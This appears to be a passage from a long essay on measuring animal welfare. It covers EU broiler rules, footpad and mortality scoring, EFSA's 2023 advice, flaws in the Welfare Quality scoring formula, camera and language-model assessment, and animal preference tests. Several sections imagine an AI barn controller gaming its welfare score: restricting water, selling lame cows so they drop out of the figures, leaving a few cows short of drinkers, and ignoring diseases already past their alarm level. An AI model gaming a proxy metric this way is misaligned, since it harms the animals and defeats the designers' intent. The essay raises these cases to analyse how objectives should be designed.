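The directive's own check can expose hidden deaths, but it would not reveal that a keeper had sent lame birds to slaughter. Under an official veterinarian's supervision, the slaughterhouse compares the reported mortality with the number of birds slaughtered and the number dead on arrival. A keeper who reports 600 deaths when 670 birds died will deliver 70 fewer birds than the report implies. If the keeper sends 40 lame birds to slaughter, they count as delivered, so the figures still match.

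Leaving culls out of the count would let keepers record birds found dead as culled. It might be better to also count birds that arrive dead at the slaughterhouse and birds that meat inspectors reject as unfit to eat. If inspectors rejected 30 of the 40 lame birds, the flock would still be over the 3.52% limit, so the keeper would gain nothing by sending them. Regulators would have to raise the limit, because even well-kept flocks have some rejected birds. A lame bird would also still go uncounted if its meat passed inspection.

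### Deaths in the first week

The directive allows an authority to excuse high mortality if the owner or keeper sufficiently explains why it was exceptional or shows that the causes were beyond their control. According to the European Commission, when flocks exceed the limit, the deaths have often occurred in the first week, and keepers blame the hatchery or the parent flock. Authorities accept this explanation but do not investigate the hatchery. The directive does not apply to hatcheries, and none of the countries the Commission audited had criteria for judging them under the EU's general rules on farm animals.

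Keepers who blame the hatchery for first-week deaths may often be right, since chicks can arrive weak or infected. But a barn that is too cold can also kill chicks that early, so the timing of the deaths does not show who is responsible. Authorities could check whether other farms supplied by the same hatchery also had high losses, which would point to the hatchery rather than the farm. Some countries already have keepers enter daily deaths in a shared database, which would make this comparison easy. In most countries, however, the slaughterhouse receives only the cumulative number of deaths, so it cannot tell whether the birds died early or late.

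The exemption also fits poorly with how the industry is organised. In France, Germany, Italy and several other countries, one company often owns the breeding flocks, the hatchery, the feed mill and the slaughterhouse, and pays keepers a set rate. A bad batch of chicks is then within the company's control, but because it is beyond the keeper's, the farm keeps its higher density and no regulator asks the company to improve the hatchery.

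An AI system that ran the barn would raise the same difficulty. If its designers scored it on first-week deaths, its score would depend partly on a hatchery it could not influence. Leaving those deaths out would give it less reason to keep newly arrived chicks warm. Comparing its first-week deaths with those on other farms supplied by the same hatchery would remove much of the hatchery's effect on the score and keep the incentive to care for the chicks.

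### Scoring feet at the slaughterhouse

Veterinarians must also look for signs of poor welfare on the carcasses, such as abnormal levels of contact dermatitis. The directive does not define "abnormal", so member states have had to set their own thresholds. Most have chosen to monitor footpad dermatitis, or sores on the underside of the foot. These develop when birds stand for a long time on wet litter high in ammonia, which burns the skin.

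Sweden introduced a three-grade scoring system for foot lesions, which Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK also adopted. The flock score that triggers action varies by country. Suppose an inspector grades 100 feet from each flock, gives half a point for a moderate lesion and two points for a severe one, and reports any flock with more than 80 points. A flock with 40 moderate and 20 severe lesions scores 60 and passes. One with 30 moderate and 35 severe lesions scores 85, so the authority contacts the keeper. Under these weights, preventing a moderate lesion from becoming severe keeps the flock's score 1.5 points lower.

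By the time of the European Commission's report, 18 member states required slaughterhouses to record footpad lesions, and 15 of them linked the results to action on farms. The UK and Spain did the same without a specific law, so these schemes covered almost 80% of EU poultry production. Keepers with persistently high scores had to correct the cause, and inspectors could check the feet of later flocks to see whether they had.

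Authorities, particularly in Denmark, told the Commission that checking birds for lesions at the slaughterhouse was a more efficient way to find problem farms than random visits. An inspector can hardly examine individual birds among several thousand, so farm visits mostly check resources. A visit also covers only one day, and the farmer may have just added fresh litter. Lesions reflect conditions over a longer period, and every flock passes through a slaughterhouse anyway. Catching, transport and slaughter do not cause the lesions, so a bad score reflects conditions on the farm.

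A random sample of 100 feet, each from a different bird, is enough for this purpose. If a fifth of the birds in a flock have lesions, between 12% and 28% of the sampled feet will usually have them. A sample of this size would easily distinguish the two farms that Heck and colleagues compared, since about one in six feet had lesions on one farm and more than half did on the other.

The scheme works only if somebody links the score to a particular farm. EFSA had designed a sampling system to measure footpad lesions at the national level, but national experts told the Commission that it did not help them decide which farms to inspect. They still needed random visits to check density and housing, because the absence of lesions does not show how much room a bird had.

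Footpad scores are probably harder to game than the mortality limit, because slaughterhouse staff grade the feet while keepers record deaths themselves. Keepers also have less reason to game them, since a bad foot score usually leads to an investigation and an order to fix the litter, whereas one flock over the mortality limit can bar a keeper from the higher density for a year. The grading is less independent where the same company owns the slaughterhouse and the birds. Some slaughterhouses now grade feet automatically, which could make the scores more consistent if someone independent checks the equipment.

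### Did the birds walk better?

The European Commission concluded that footpad scoring had led to "the most systematic improvements in animal welfare". Some countries phased out old barns that could not meet the humidity limit in cold weather and where many chickens had foot lesions, so these barns did badly on both an input limit and an outcome measure. The Commission also reported that better litter was credited with reducing two gut diseases, coccidiosis and necrotic enteritis.

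The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The Commission gives no lesion rates from before and after scoring began, even for Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, which had some of the longest-running schemes. It acknowledges that member states and the industry had done little to assess the directive's effects, and it relied on its own audits and a workshop with national experts, some of them from the authorities that ran the schemes. The account of the old barns is plausible, but it does not show how many birds benefited or by how much.

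The Commission also does not report whether birds became less lame or more active. It notes that footpad lesions tend to occur with hock burns and breast blisters, which may indicate lameness because a bird that cannot walk spends more time sitting in the litter. But this correlation does not show that drier litter reduces lameness, since a bird too heavy for its legs can sit on dry litter and have no footpad lesions. The missing information on lameness is a serious gap because lame broilers in experiments chose feed containing a painkiller, which suggests that lameness is painful.

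Farmers reduced lesions partly by slaughtering birds younger, before they developed mobility problems. The Commission counts this as preventing a decline in welfare, and it spares each bird what may be its worst days. But if birds are slaughtered at 2 kg instead of 2.5 kg, producing the same weight of meat takes 25% more birds. The density limit does not prevent this, because 42 kg per square metre allows 21 of the lighter birds, compared with 17 of the heavier ones. The lesion rate per bird would fall while more birds passed through hatcheries, lorries and slaughterhouses. Whether that is progress depends on whether suffering is counted per bird or per kilogram of meat, a choice left to whoever uses the footpad score.

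A barn controller rewarded for clean feet could learn worse methods, such as restricting water, because the wettest litter in one of the barns described earlier was under the drinkers. A required minimum water supply would prevent this. The controller would also learn slowly from slaughterhouse scores alone, because a barn produces only about seven flocks a year. Its designers would be tempted to train it on a measure available sooner, such as litter moisture, and keep the foot scores out of training to check the results.

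### EFSA's advice in 2023

The Commission later asked EFSA for scientific advice on revising the directive. EFSA's response, *Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), recommended much stricter minimum inputs along with a set of outcome measures.

| | Directive of 2007 | EFSA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum density | 33, 39 or 42 kg per square metre | 11 kg per square metre |
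| Ammonia | 20 parts per million (above 33 kg) | 15 parts per million |
| Carbon dioxide | 3,000 parts per million (above 33 kg) | No figure, for lack of evidence |
| Growth rate | No limit | At most 50 g a day |
| Covered outdoor area (veranda) | Not required | From two weeks of age |
| Measures at slaughter | Mortality (above 33 kg); signs of disease and dermatitis, with no set thresholds | Total mortality, wounds, rejected carcasses and footpad lesions, scored the same way everywhere |

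Nielsen and colleagues reached the figure of 11 kg in two ways. Experts estimated how density affects footpad lesions and the share of time that birds spend walking. A separate model estimated the floor space that birds need for their normal behaviour. The model covered nine behavioural needs, according to EFSA's plain-language summary of the opinion. Above 11 kg, the panel expected birds to have more lesions, walk less and lack the space to behave normally.

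The panel was 66–100% certain of this conclusion, so it allowed up to about a one in three chance of being wrong. The panel's density figure marks where harm begins, but it doesn't show how much worse 20 kg is than 11, or 42 than 33. A regulator would need to know that to weigh welfare against cost.

The barn that held 20,000 birds at the top density of 42 kg per square metre would hold about 5,240 of the same weight at 11 kg per square metre. Farming groups objected the day the opinion came out. In their joint statement, *EFSA Scientific Opinion on broilers on farms* (2023), they complained that the Commission had given EFSA a particularly narrow mandate on animal welfare, and they predicted the loss of most of the European poultry sector. The change would certainly be expensive, since keeping the same total weight of birds at any one time would take almost four times the floor space now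 used in the top tier. But this is an argument about what society should pay for, and it does not show that birds kept at 42 kg per square metre have enough room.

If the panel is right about space, the directive is flawed in allowing higher densities in return for low mortality. A skilled keeper can hold mortality below 3.52% in a barn where the birds have too little room to walk or scratch in the litter. The directive then permits more crowding, which further restricts behaviour that the death rate does not measure. This is the problem of omitted attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, except that here the law itself permits the trade-off. A fixed maximum density would prevent it, because keepers could not exceed the limit whatever outcomes they achieved.

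The limit on growth addresses a cause of harm that better litter or ventilation can only partly offset. Over many generations, breeders have selected birds for rapid growth and other economic traits. Nielsen and colleagues link this selection to skeletal and muscular disorders that make it harder for birds to walk, and so to reach food and water. At 50 g a day, a bird would need about 50 days to reach 2.5 kg, whereas farms now slaughter most broilers at 28 to 42 days.

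Outcome measures are still useful under EFSA's approach. A barn can meet every limit on the day of an inspection and have wet litter a week later, which will be visible in the condition of the birds' feet. The four slaughter measures also make up for one another's weaknesses to some extent. The panel's measure of total mortality includes culls, so on its own it would leave farms with an incentive to send lame birds to slaughter rather than cull them. The count of rejected carcasses would catch some of those birds. Because the panel wants farms to record mortality weekly, inspectors could at least see when the deaths occurred.

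None of the four measures covers how the birds walked, which nobody can observe on a carcass. The panel includes impaired walking among its "iceberg indicators", signs that can reveal several welfare problems at once, but somebody has to look for it while the birds are alive. Protocols that combine many signs into one farm assessment include it for that reason.

### The revision of 2026

The EU is revising its rules. The Commission opened a public consultation in September 2025. It planned to base its proposal on scientific evidence, particularly EFSA's, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches public consultation on revision of on-farm animal welfare rules*. In July 2026, it published a livestock strategy. Fitto, Hansen and Várhelyi (2026), in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Fitto, Commissioner Hansen and Commissioner Várhelyi*, promised proposals on laying hens and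 broilers by the end of the year. Adams (2026), in *EU publishes livestock strategy*, reports that the proposals would include practical welfare indicators for use on farms. Animal Law Europe notes in *What does the ‘Livestock’ Strategy really mean for animals?* that the strategy itself creates no legal obligations.

A draft leaked in November. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) gives 9 December as the expected date of the formal proposal and warns that the text could still change. Most of the coverage concerns cages for hens and the killing of male chicks. According to Rios Herruzo's *La UE se abre a una nueva era de bienestar en aves* (2026), the draft would also require farms and slaughterhouses to report a common set of welfare indicators, including an on-farm assessment of walking ability for broilers.

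Press accounts of the draft mention no new density limit for broilers, and its cost estimate suggests that the Commission does not intend a large cut. Rios Herruzo reports an expected cost increase of 0.014 euro cents per kilogram of chicken meat. The UK once estimated that applying the 2007 directive would cost about €71 million over eight years, mainly because it had decided not to allow the top density. Cutting densities to near 11 kg per square metre would cost far more than 0.014 cents per kilogram of meat. The new law may therefore adopt more of EFSA's advice on measuring outcomes than of its advice on space.

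Spanish egg producers have raised a fair objection to one of the new indicators for hens, damaged plumage at the slaughterhouse. They argue that feathers can deteriorate during transport, which the farm does not control. Scoring footpad lesions avoids this problem. Scoring walking ability does too, because assessors would observe the birds before they leave the farm, but it brings back two difficulties that foot scoring had largely solved. Heck and colleagues' five assessors agreed much less closely on gait than on foot lesions. And if keepers score their own birds, the people being judged will produce the record, as they did in US nursing homes.

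## Combining many signs into one farm welfare score

Footpad lesions, deaths and gait each show part of how a flock is faring. A shopper comparing two brands of milk would probably prefer one score for the whole farm, and a barn controller can only maximise a single score. Europe's best-known method for producing such a score comes from Welfare Quality, a research project that ran from 2004 to 2009 and wrote protocols for cattle, pigs and poultry. Researchers have since tested the dairy cow protocol on hundreds of farms.

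### From 33 measures to one class

Assessing a herd of 25 dairy cows takes about four and a half hours, and a herd of 200 takes nearly eight. The assessor tests how close the cows let a person come, watches them lie down, examines a sample of them for wounds, dirt and lameness, inspects the drinkers, and asks the farmer about deaths and dehorning. A formula then combines 33 measures into 12 criteria, the criteria into four principles, and the principles into one welfare class for the farm.

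| Principle | Criteria | Main measures for dairy cows |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | Hunger; thirst | Very thin cows; number and cleanliness of drinkers |
| Good housing | Resting comfort; temperature; ease of movement | Lying down and dirt; no measure yet; tethering |
| Good health | Injuries; disease; pain from procedures | Lameness and skin damage; signs of disease and deaths; dehorning and tail docking |
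| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour; other behaviour; relationship with people; emotional state | Butting; time at pasture; approach distance; an observer's rating of mood |

Most of these are outcome measures. For thirst, though, assessors look at the drinkers instead of the animals, because visible signs such as sunken eyes appear very late.

Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither good nor bad. For lameness, the first step is an index:

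index = 100 − (2 × % moderately lame + 7 × % severely lame) / 7.

A curve then turns the index into a score. The designers fitted such curves to the judgments of experts who had scored imaginary farms. For a herd with no moderately lame cows, the curve gives these results:

| Cows severely lame | Lameness score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 47 |
| 20% | 29 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

When 10% of a herd is severely lame, curing those cows adds 53 points to the score. Curing half of a herd in which every cow is severely lame adds only 9, although it helps five times as many cows.

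The final step compares the four principle scores with fixed thresholds (Botreau, Veissier and Perny, 2009, *Overall assessment of animal welfare*).

| Class | Minimum on every principle | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | At least 80 on two principles |
| Enhanced | 20 | At least 55 on two principles |
| Acceptable | 10 | At least 20 on three principles |

Farms that miss all of these are "not classified". Botreau and colleagues tried five versions of the rule on 69 farms. The strictest, which required a farm to reach the higher threshold on all four principles, left 51% of farms unclassified. The version they chose left 14% unclassified and agreed better with the general impressions of observers who visited the farms. The standard for "acceptable" therefore partly reflects what farms were already achieving.

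### How far a good score can make up for a bad one

With a simple average, a farm could offset lame cows with clean ones. *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare in the Welfare Quality® scheme* explains that most people reject this kind of compensation, so the designers used a formula called a Choquet integral. It starts from the lowest score and adds only part of the gap to the next one. For two scores,

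result = lower score + weight × (higher score − lower score).

The injuries criterion combines a farm's scores for lameness and skin damage. It takes the lower score and adds a fraction of the gap between the two. The fraction is 0.56 if lameness has the higher score and 0.31 if skin damage does. A farm with 60 for lameness and 40 for skin damage gets 40 + 0.56 × 20 ≈ 51, and a farm with the scores reversed gets 46. The two weights add up to 0.87 instead of 1, as they would in an ordinary weighted average, so a farm with uneven scores loses some points.

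The penalty is too mild to protect against extremes. If every cow were severely lame but had perfect skin, the farm would still score 31 for injuries. The disease criterion penalizes extremes even less. It divides signs of disease into eight groups and gives each a warning or an alarm when it passes a set level, with an alarm counting three times as much as a warning. Mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, triggers an alarm when it affects 17.5% of cows, and further cases don't lower the score. A herd in which every cow had mastitis but no other disease would score about 65, well above neutral.

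The thresholds between classes add another distortion. Botreau and colleagues describe a farm that scores 35 for feeding, 55 for housing, 20 for health and 50 for behaviour, and is classed as acceptable. Raising health to 54 would be a major improvement but would not change the farm's class, while raising behaviour to 55 would make it enhanced. Under the rule they adopted, the farm would also remain acceptable if health fell to 19, because its other three scores are above 20. They suggest instead that losing that point would make the farm unclassified, which would give the farmer a reason to work on health. The protocol later allowed farms to fall five points short of each threshold, which moves the problem to slightly different scores.

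### The weight of the water trough

Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014), in *Navigating the iceberg*, assessed 92 dairy farms in England and Wales to see whether a shorter visit could give the same welfare class as the full protocol. All the farms were classed as either acceptable or enhanced, and the thirst criterion alone predicted the right class for 88% of them. An assessor could measure it in 15 minutes, and adding more measures generally did not improve the prediction. They did not recommend this shortcut. They concluded that thirst probably had so much influence because of an unintended effect of how the protocol combines scores, which makes the class less credible.

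The 88% figure calls for some caution because, with only two classes, even a poor predictor is often right. *Implementing Welfare Quality® in UK assurance schemes* (Heath, Lin and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper on the 92 farms, reports that assessors collected enough data to calculate a class for only 7% of them, so most of the classes in the prediction study presumably relied on estimates of missing values.

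A larger study with a different method supports the same conclusion. In *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores*, de Graaf, Ampe and colleagues (2018) took records from 491 European herds, replaced one measure at a time with the worst or best value in the data, and recalculated each herd's class.

| Measure changed | Herds dropping a class at the worst value | Herds gaining a class at the best value |
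|---|---|---|
| Very thin cows | 53% | 5% |
| Length of water trough | 26% | 19% |
| Observer's rating of mood | 24% | 7% |
| Cleanliness of drinkers | 23% | 8% |
| Lameness | 6% | 5% |
| Any single disease measure | 1–2% | 0–1% |

Part of the explanation is that the thirst score rises steeply. A herd of 100 cows with 3.9 metres of trough scores 3 out of 100. With 6 metres, clean water and at least two drinkers within reach of every cow, it scores 100. Good feeding also has only two criteria, so each has a large effect, while the many measures of disease share one criterion. Some of the emphasis on thirst was deliberate. According to the trade site 3tres3, in *Welfare Evaluation*, the experts behind the protocol considered thirst worse than hunger. But de Graaf and colleagues treat the effects of the number of measures and the method of combining them as unintended.

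This emphasis might be justified if drinkers were a very reliable indicator of thirst. EFSA accepts measuring water provision instead of the animal's response, but de Graaf and colleagues knew of no test of whether these measures reflect thirst in dairy cows. In any case, a short trough would not justify overlooking the cows' udders and feet. One farm rated enhanced in the British study had a mastitis rate of 89%, and 30% of the cows on one farm rated acceptable were severely lame. De Graaf and colleagues calculate that a farm could in theory be rated acceptable even if every cow were severely lame.

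*Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows to fit experts’ opinion* (2023) revised the formula. The thirst score now rises gradually with the supply of drinkers, and the disease criterion uses only the three worst disease scores, so better scores for other diseases cannot offset them. Health has more influence as a result, but the overall scores match the experts' opinions only slightly better than before.

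The individual measures can be useful even if the class is not. The review *Animal-based welfare indicators for dairy cows and their validity and practicality* notes that the protocol is widely accepted and helps identify risks on particular farms. Heath and colleagues suggest using the measures separately, and two British certification schemes used the results to choose measures for their own assessments.

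### Other assessors, other months

The class also depends on which assessor visits. The seven assessors in the British study were professionals with at least a year's experience and two days of training in the protocol. In their last joint session, five of them scored the same 19 cows. Their estimates of the share of cows with a skin lesion or swelling ranged from 42% to 95%. Estimates for moderate lameness ranged from 25% to 63%, and for dirty udders from 20% to 89%.

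The mood rating depends even more on the observer. The assessor watches the herd for up to 20 minutes and then marks how strongly each of 20 words, such as "relaxed", "bored" or "happy", describes it. *The future of farm animal welfare science* (Widowski and Chou, 2026) describes a review of 193 papers on such ratings, which found that researchers varied widely in how they chose the words and trained the observers. This variation matters because the rating can move so many herds down a class.

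One British assessor said a herd always inspected in February would get different results from one always inspected in August, because cows at pasture have different skin and less dirt on them. The protocol's designers had housed cattle in mind. Knierim and colleagues recommend checking that a measure gives similar results on different days when nothing important on the farm has changed. They warn that behaviour is especially likely to vary with the weather and small changes in routine.

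Records that farms already keep would be cheaper than a full day's visit, but they are a poor replacement. A study of 73 Danish dairy herds compared direct observations of the cows with an index based on treatments, reproduction and slaughterhouse findings. The two were related when the index covered the 180 days before the visit, but too weakly for the records to replace observation. Dropping any of the direct measures would also lose information that the others miss. *Time-Consuming, but Necessary* covers 96 outcome measures from 51 English dairy farms. Lameness was related to 33 of the others, more than any other measure, but most correlations between measures were weak to moderate.

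### Cameras, microphones and language models

Machines could make such observations every day. Using sensors to monitor animals continuously is called precision livestock farming. To assess gait, software marks points on a passing cow's back and legs, follows them from frame to frame, and calculates features such as stride length and the arch of the back. To analyse calls, it separates each one from barn noise and converts it into a picture of pitch over time. It also checks faces for changes that observers have linked to pain, such as a change in ear position or tension around the eyes.

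In each case, a model learns to match these features to labels. Human observers usually supply the labels for gait and faces, while calls can be labelled by the situation in which the animal made them, such as isolation or feeding. Foris and colleagues (2025), in *AI for One Welfare*, warn that labels for lameness and ear position may be poor because observers often disagree. If one assessor finds 25% of the cows lame and another finds 63%, a camera that reproduces one assessor's scores perfectly will not match the other's.

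A model may also perform poorly on unfamiliar farms. If developers train and test it on different images from the same barns, it may do well by recognising the floor, the lighting or particular cows. A fair test uses only farms that contributed no training data. Foris and colleagues report that models often lack independent checks across different farms, and that training data from too few farms limit how well a model works elsewhere.

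Large multimodal models, which handle both images and text, need less specialised training. Foris and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on one of the protocol's simplest tasks, deciding whether parts of a cow are clean or dirty. They gave it the protocol's instructions and four labelled examples for each body part, then showed it eight test images per body part, half clean and half dirty, ten times each. The images came from auditor training materials, and two experts had labelled them.

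| Body part | Correct answers | Dirty images it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Hind leg | 71% | 100% |
| Hindquarter | 62% | 100% |
| Udder | 52% | 75% |

These results are for the version of the images that worked best, which showed only the relevant body part. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model was almost useless for udders. It recognised every dirty leg partly because it called so many legs dirty, including about six in ten of the clean ones. Brown markings on the coat may have misled it. The test used very few images, and newer models would probably do better, but they would still depend on the experts' definition of dirt.

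Foris and colleagues also ask who chooses what these systems measure. Companies with purely commercial aims might spread unvalidated measures, use them to support more intensive farming, and withhold the algorithms and data from farmers and authorities. Animal protection groups acting alone might promote untested measures of emotion or build tools that farmers find impractical. Foris and colleagues want animal welfare scientists involved from the start. That would help make the measures valid, but deciding how much pasture should count against lameness is partly a value judgment. The choice of model may also introduce value judgments, since general-purpose models already differ in how much weight their outputs give to animals' interests.

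Even an accurate system can make care worse. Farmers who trust it may look at their animals less often, and developers may raise the threshold for alarms because nobody can respond to all of them.

### Validating a measure of feeling

All these scores assume that each measure changes with the state it stands for. The philosopher Heather Browning has explained why this is hard to establish for feelings. Scientists usually validate an indicator by changing the thing it is meant to measure and checking that the indicator changes too. But the only evidence that a cow's pain has changed is another indicator, which also needs validation.

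Browning's own solution is robustness. If several indicators that work in different ways all change together, the best explanation may be that they are responding to the same underlying state. With three indicators, we can even estimate how closely each one follows that state, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose that gait correlates 0.42 with facial expression and 0.35 with time spent lying down, while facial expression correlates 0.30 with lying time. Each of these figures is then the product of two indicators' correlations with the hidden state, so the correlation of gait with that state is

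√(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.70.

In principle, researchers could estimate the validity of a newborn pain scale in the same way.

The assumption about errors is demanding. Suppose one person scores both gait and faces, and expects lame cows to look miserable. If this raised the correlation between the two scores from 0.42 to 0.60, the formula would put gait at 0.84, even though the gait measure had not improved.

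The indicators might also agree because they share a cause other than the feeling being measured. A cow's heart rate and calls may both change when she is frightened, but also when she is excited about going out to pasture. Welfare Footprint, a project that estimates how much pain animals experience over their lives, argues that an indicator is generally more valid the closer it is to the biological processes that produce the feeling. Treatments can help tell these causes apart. If a painkiller improves a cow's gait and relaxes her face, pain is a more likely cause of her earlier gait and expression than excitement or a stiff joint.

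Agreement of this kind between indicators seems good enough for practical decisions if the indicators have different weaknesses and researchers have tested the main alternative explanations. It would not convince someone who doubts that cows feel anything. It also cannot validate the Welfare Quality class, which combines different problems instead of measuring one state in several ways. Agreement among signs of pain can show that a cow is in pain, but not how many hours at pasture would make up for it.

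### A dairy barn run for the class

Suppose a company made the original Welfare Quality class the only objective of a system that could order equipment, group cows, arrange treatment and sell animals. The system would probably start by improving the water troughs. *Obtaining an animal welfare status in Norwegian dairy herds* cites a Dutch study in which better water provision was the most effective way for low-ranked herds to reach a higher class. This might help the cows, but once the herd had reached a higher class, the system would have little reason to treat foot problems.

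The system would also learn to ignore some problems. If it could not bring mastitis below 17.5% of cows, reducing mastitis from 80% to 20% would not improve the score. Two diseases just above their alarm levels lower the score more than one disease that affects every cow, so the system might concentrate on whichever diseases were easiest to bring below those levels. The class has only four values, and none of the 491 herds that de Graaf and colleagues studied reached the highest, so much of the time the system would have no reason to improve anything.

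The protocol can also overlook a small group of thirsty cows. The herd's thirst score is the lowest group score for which groups with that score or a lower one contain at least 15% of the cows. In a herd of 100, the system could therefore keep 14 cows in a pen without enough drinkers and lose no points.

Selling animals would be another easy way to improve the score. The protocol's death rate includes cows that die, are put down by the farmer or go to emergency slaughter, but not those sent to ordinary slaughter. A lame cow sent to ordinary slaughter would disappear from the lameness figures without counting as a death. The lame cows that stayed might even raise the herd's score for its relationship with people, since they let people come closer. If a camera graded dirt as GPT-4o did, the system might also learn to replace brown-legged cows.

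Some of these gaps need fixes other than better weights. Water provision would work better as a minimum requirement of 6 centimetres of clean trough per cow, with no points awarded for it. The designer could set separate upper limits for severe lameness and mastitis that no other score could offset. The designer could also keep the system from controlling the grouping and sale of cows, and have assessors track individual cows between visits, including those that leave the herd.

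## Letting the being's own choices guide the system

The Welfare Quality protocol measures how long dairy cows spend at pasture, but not how much they want to be there. Researchers can find that out by letting the cows choose. A designer can base an objective on such choices, as well as on inputs and outcomes, because they show what the being goes to when it can. Unlike the earlier wishes of a person with dementia, these choices concern what the being wants now.

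### Making animals pay

In a preference test, an animal can reach two or more options, and a researcher records where it goes and how long it stays. This ranks the options but does not show how much the animal cares about the difference. In a demand test, the animal has to work to reach an option, usually by pushing a door, and the researcher makes the door heavier until the animal gives up.

The biologist Marian Dawkins brought the idea of demand elasticity from economics into animal welfare research in 1983. An animal's demand for something is inelastic if it keeps coming as access takes more effort, and elastic if it soon stops. Suppose that doubling the weight of a door cuts a hen's visits from 20 a day to 18. The elasticity is log(18/20) / log 2, or about −0.15. If her visits fell to 10, it would be −1, which would suggest that what is behind the door is more of a luxury to her.

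Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) used this method on 16 farm-raised mink in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. The fur trade had argued that the good health and breeding success of farmed mink showed that they had adapted to cages. Each mink had an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One led to a pool about 1.5 metres long, with water 20 centimetres deep. Others held a hay nest, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys, or new objects each day, such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how heavy a door the mink would open for space alone. The researchers set the door weights at six levels between zero and 1.25 kg, for a week each.

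The pool came first on all four of the researchers' measures of value, including elasticity and the heaviest weight the mink pushed to reach it. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay nest, which came second.

The researchers then blocked access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 34% without the pool and by 50% without food, but did not rise when the mink lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. The team's manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the first two rises as not significantly different, but its test statistic (t = 2.47) would normally be significant with 14 animals, so there is probably an error in either the description or the statistic. Cortisol also rises with activity, and the mink that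 became most active without the pool tended to have the largest increases. More importantly, these mink had been using the pool for weeks, and mink that have never seen one may not miss it in the same way.

### Pasture against fresh feed

Fewer than 5% of the 10 million milking cows in the United States can go out to pasture in the grazing season. Von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, trained 22 cows to push open a weighted gate. In the first phase, the gate led to fresh feed, which cows want most just after milking. In the second, it led to pasture, and the cows could eat the same feed freely in the barn. The weight on the gate started at 7 kg and rose by 7 kg each day until the cows stopped opening it.

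On average, the cows pushed at most 36.9 kg for feed and 31.2 kg for pasture, a difference that was not statistically significant. They pushed harder for pasture after the evening milking (29.3 kg) than after the morning one (23.6 kg), probably because the daytime sun can make them uncomfortably hot.

The study's title claims slightly more than these results support. The figures imply a confidence interval for the difference from about 2 kg in favour of pasture to 13 kg in favour of feed, so the cows may still have valued feed a good deal more. The researchers also expected the cows to push nearly as hard as they could for feed. If some cows reached their physical limit for both rewards, the test could not show which they wanted more. Even so, well-fed cows pushed roughly 30 kg to go outside, so their wish to do so was probably more than a passing whim.

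### Do lame chickens choose painkillers?

Animals can also choose a treatment. Danbury and colleagues (2000) taught lame and sound chickens to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen (*Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*). Given both feeds, lame birds took more of the treated one than sound birds did, and the lamest took the highest proportion. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes a similar result, in which arthritic rats dosed themselves with painkillers while healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

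The chicken result is less secure than its frequent citation suggests. *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* (Caplen, Baker and colleagues, 2013) points out that lame birds did not have more carprofen in their blood than non-lame birds at the end of the trial. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* (Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 2011 study failed to replicate the result.

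In other experiments, researchers gave birds the drug and watched them move. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, lame birds took about 34 seconds to complete an obstacle course without carprofen and 18 seconds with it. Sound birds took 11 seconds. Hothersall and colleagues found that lame birds stood longer in shallow water before sitting down if they had received carprofen or meloxicam, a related drug. Neither drug made them cross an obstacle in their pen more often. Both drugs reduce inflammation, so they might loosen a stiff joint without relieving pain. Together, these results make it likely that lameness hurts, but the birds' choice of feed is only part of the evidence.

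### Feeding led by the baby

Even a premature baby can turn away from a bottle. Hospitals often feed these babies set amounts at set times. In cue-based feeding, a nurse instead starts when the baby wakes and searches for the nipple, and stops when it turns away or falls asleep.

In 2001, McCain and colleagues published a trial of a partly cue-based method in 81 premature babies. If a baby was asleep at feeding time, the nurse tried again half an hour later and used a feeding tube if the baby still did not wake. Babies fed this way took all their feeds by mouth after an average of 5 days, compared with 10 under standard care. In a 2016 Cochrane review, Watson and McGuire pooled nine studies of cue-based feeding with 593 babies. Babies fed on cue moved from tube to mouth about five and a half days sooner but gained 1.4 grams less per kilogram of body weight each day, or about 20 grams a week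 for a 2 kg baby. Watson and McGuire rated the evidence as low quality, partly because staff knew which method each baby was receiving.

If welfare is healthy functioning, the slower growth may be a harm. It could also mean that scheduled feeding gives some babies more milk than they want. In either case, McCain's method avoids the worst outcome. The baby influences when and how it feeds, but if it sleeps through a feed, it still gets milk by tube.

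### What choices leave out

A preference test covers only the options researchers offer. The cows could choose pasture, but this did not show whether they wanted grass, soft ground or open air. *Dairy cow preference for different types of outdoor access* (Smid, Weary and colleagues) notes that little is known about this, and compares pasture with an outdoor bed of sand. The answer matters to a farm that has a yard but no fields. An animal's preference for one option also does not show that the option is good, since a hen offered two wet patches of litter may pick the drier one.

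Past experience also affects choices, as *Daytime summer access to pasture vs. free-stall barn in dairy cows* points out. A cow that has always lived indoors may hesitate at the door because the field is unfamiliar, so von Keyserlingk and colleagues kept their cows on pasture for five days before testing them.

Some of an animal's choices harm it later. Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, gives the examples of eating unhealthy food and licking wounds. Broiler chickens may be a more serious case, because a fast-growing bird that eats as much as it wants may become too heavy for its legs.

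Illness can also suppress choices when they matter most. A baby with an infection may stop showing hunger, and a lame bird may be unable to push a door even if it badly wants what is behind it. Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* describes one experiment that didn't require birds to push a door. They could eat on one side of the pen, where small pegs stopped them from sitting, or sit on the other side, where they could not eat.

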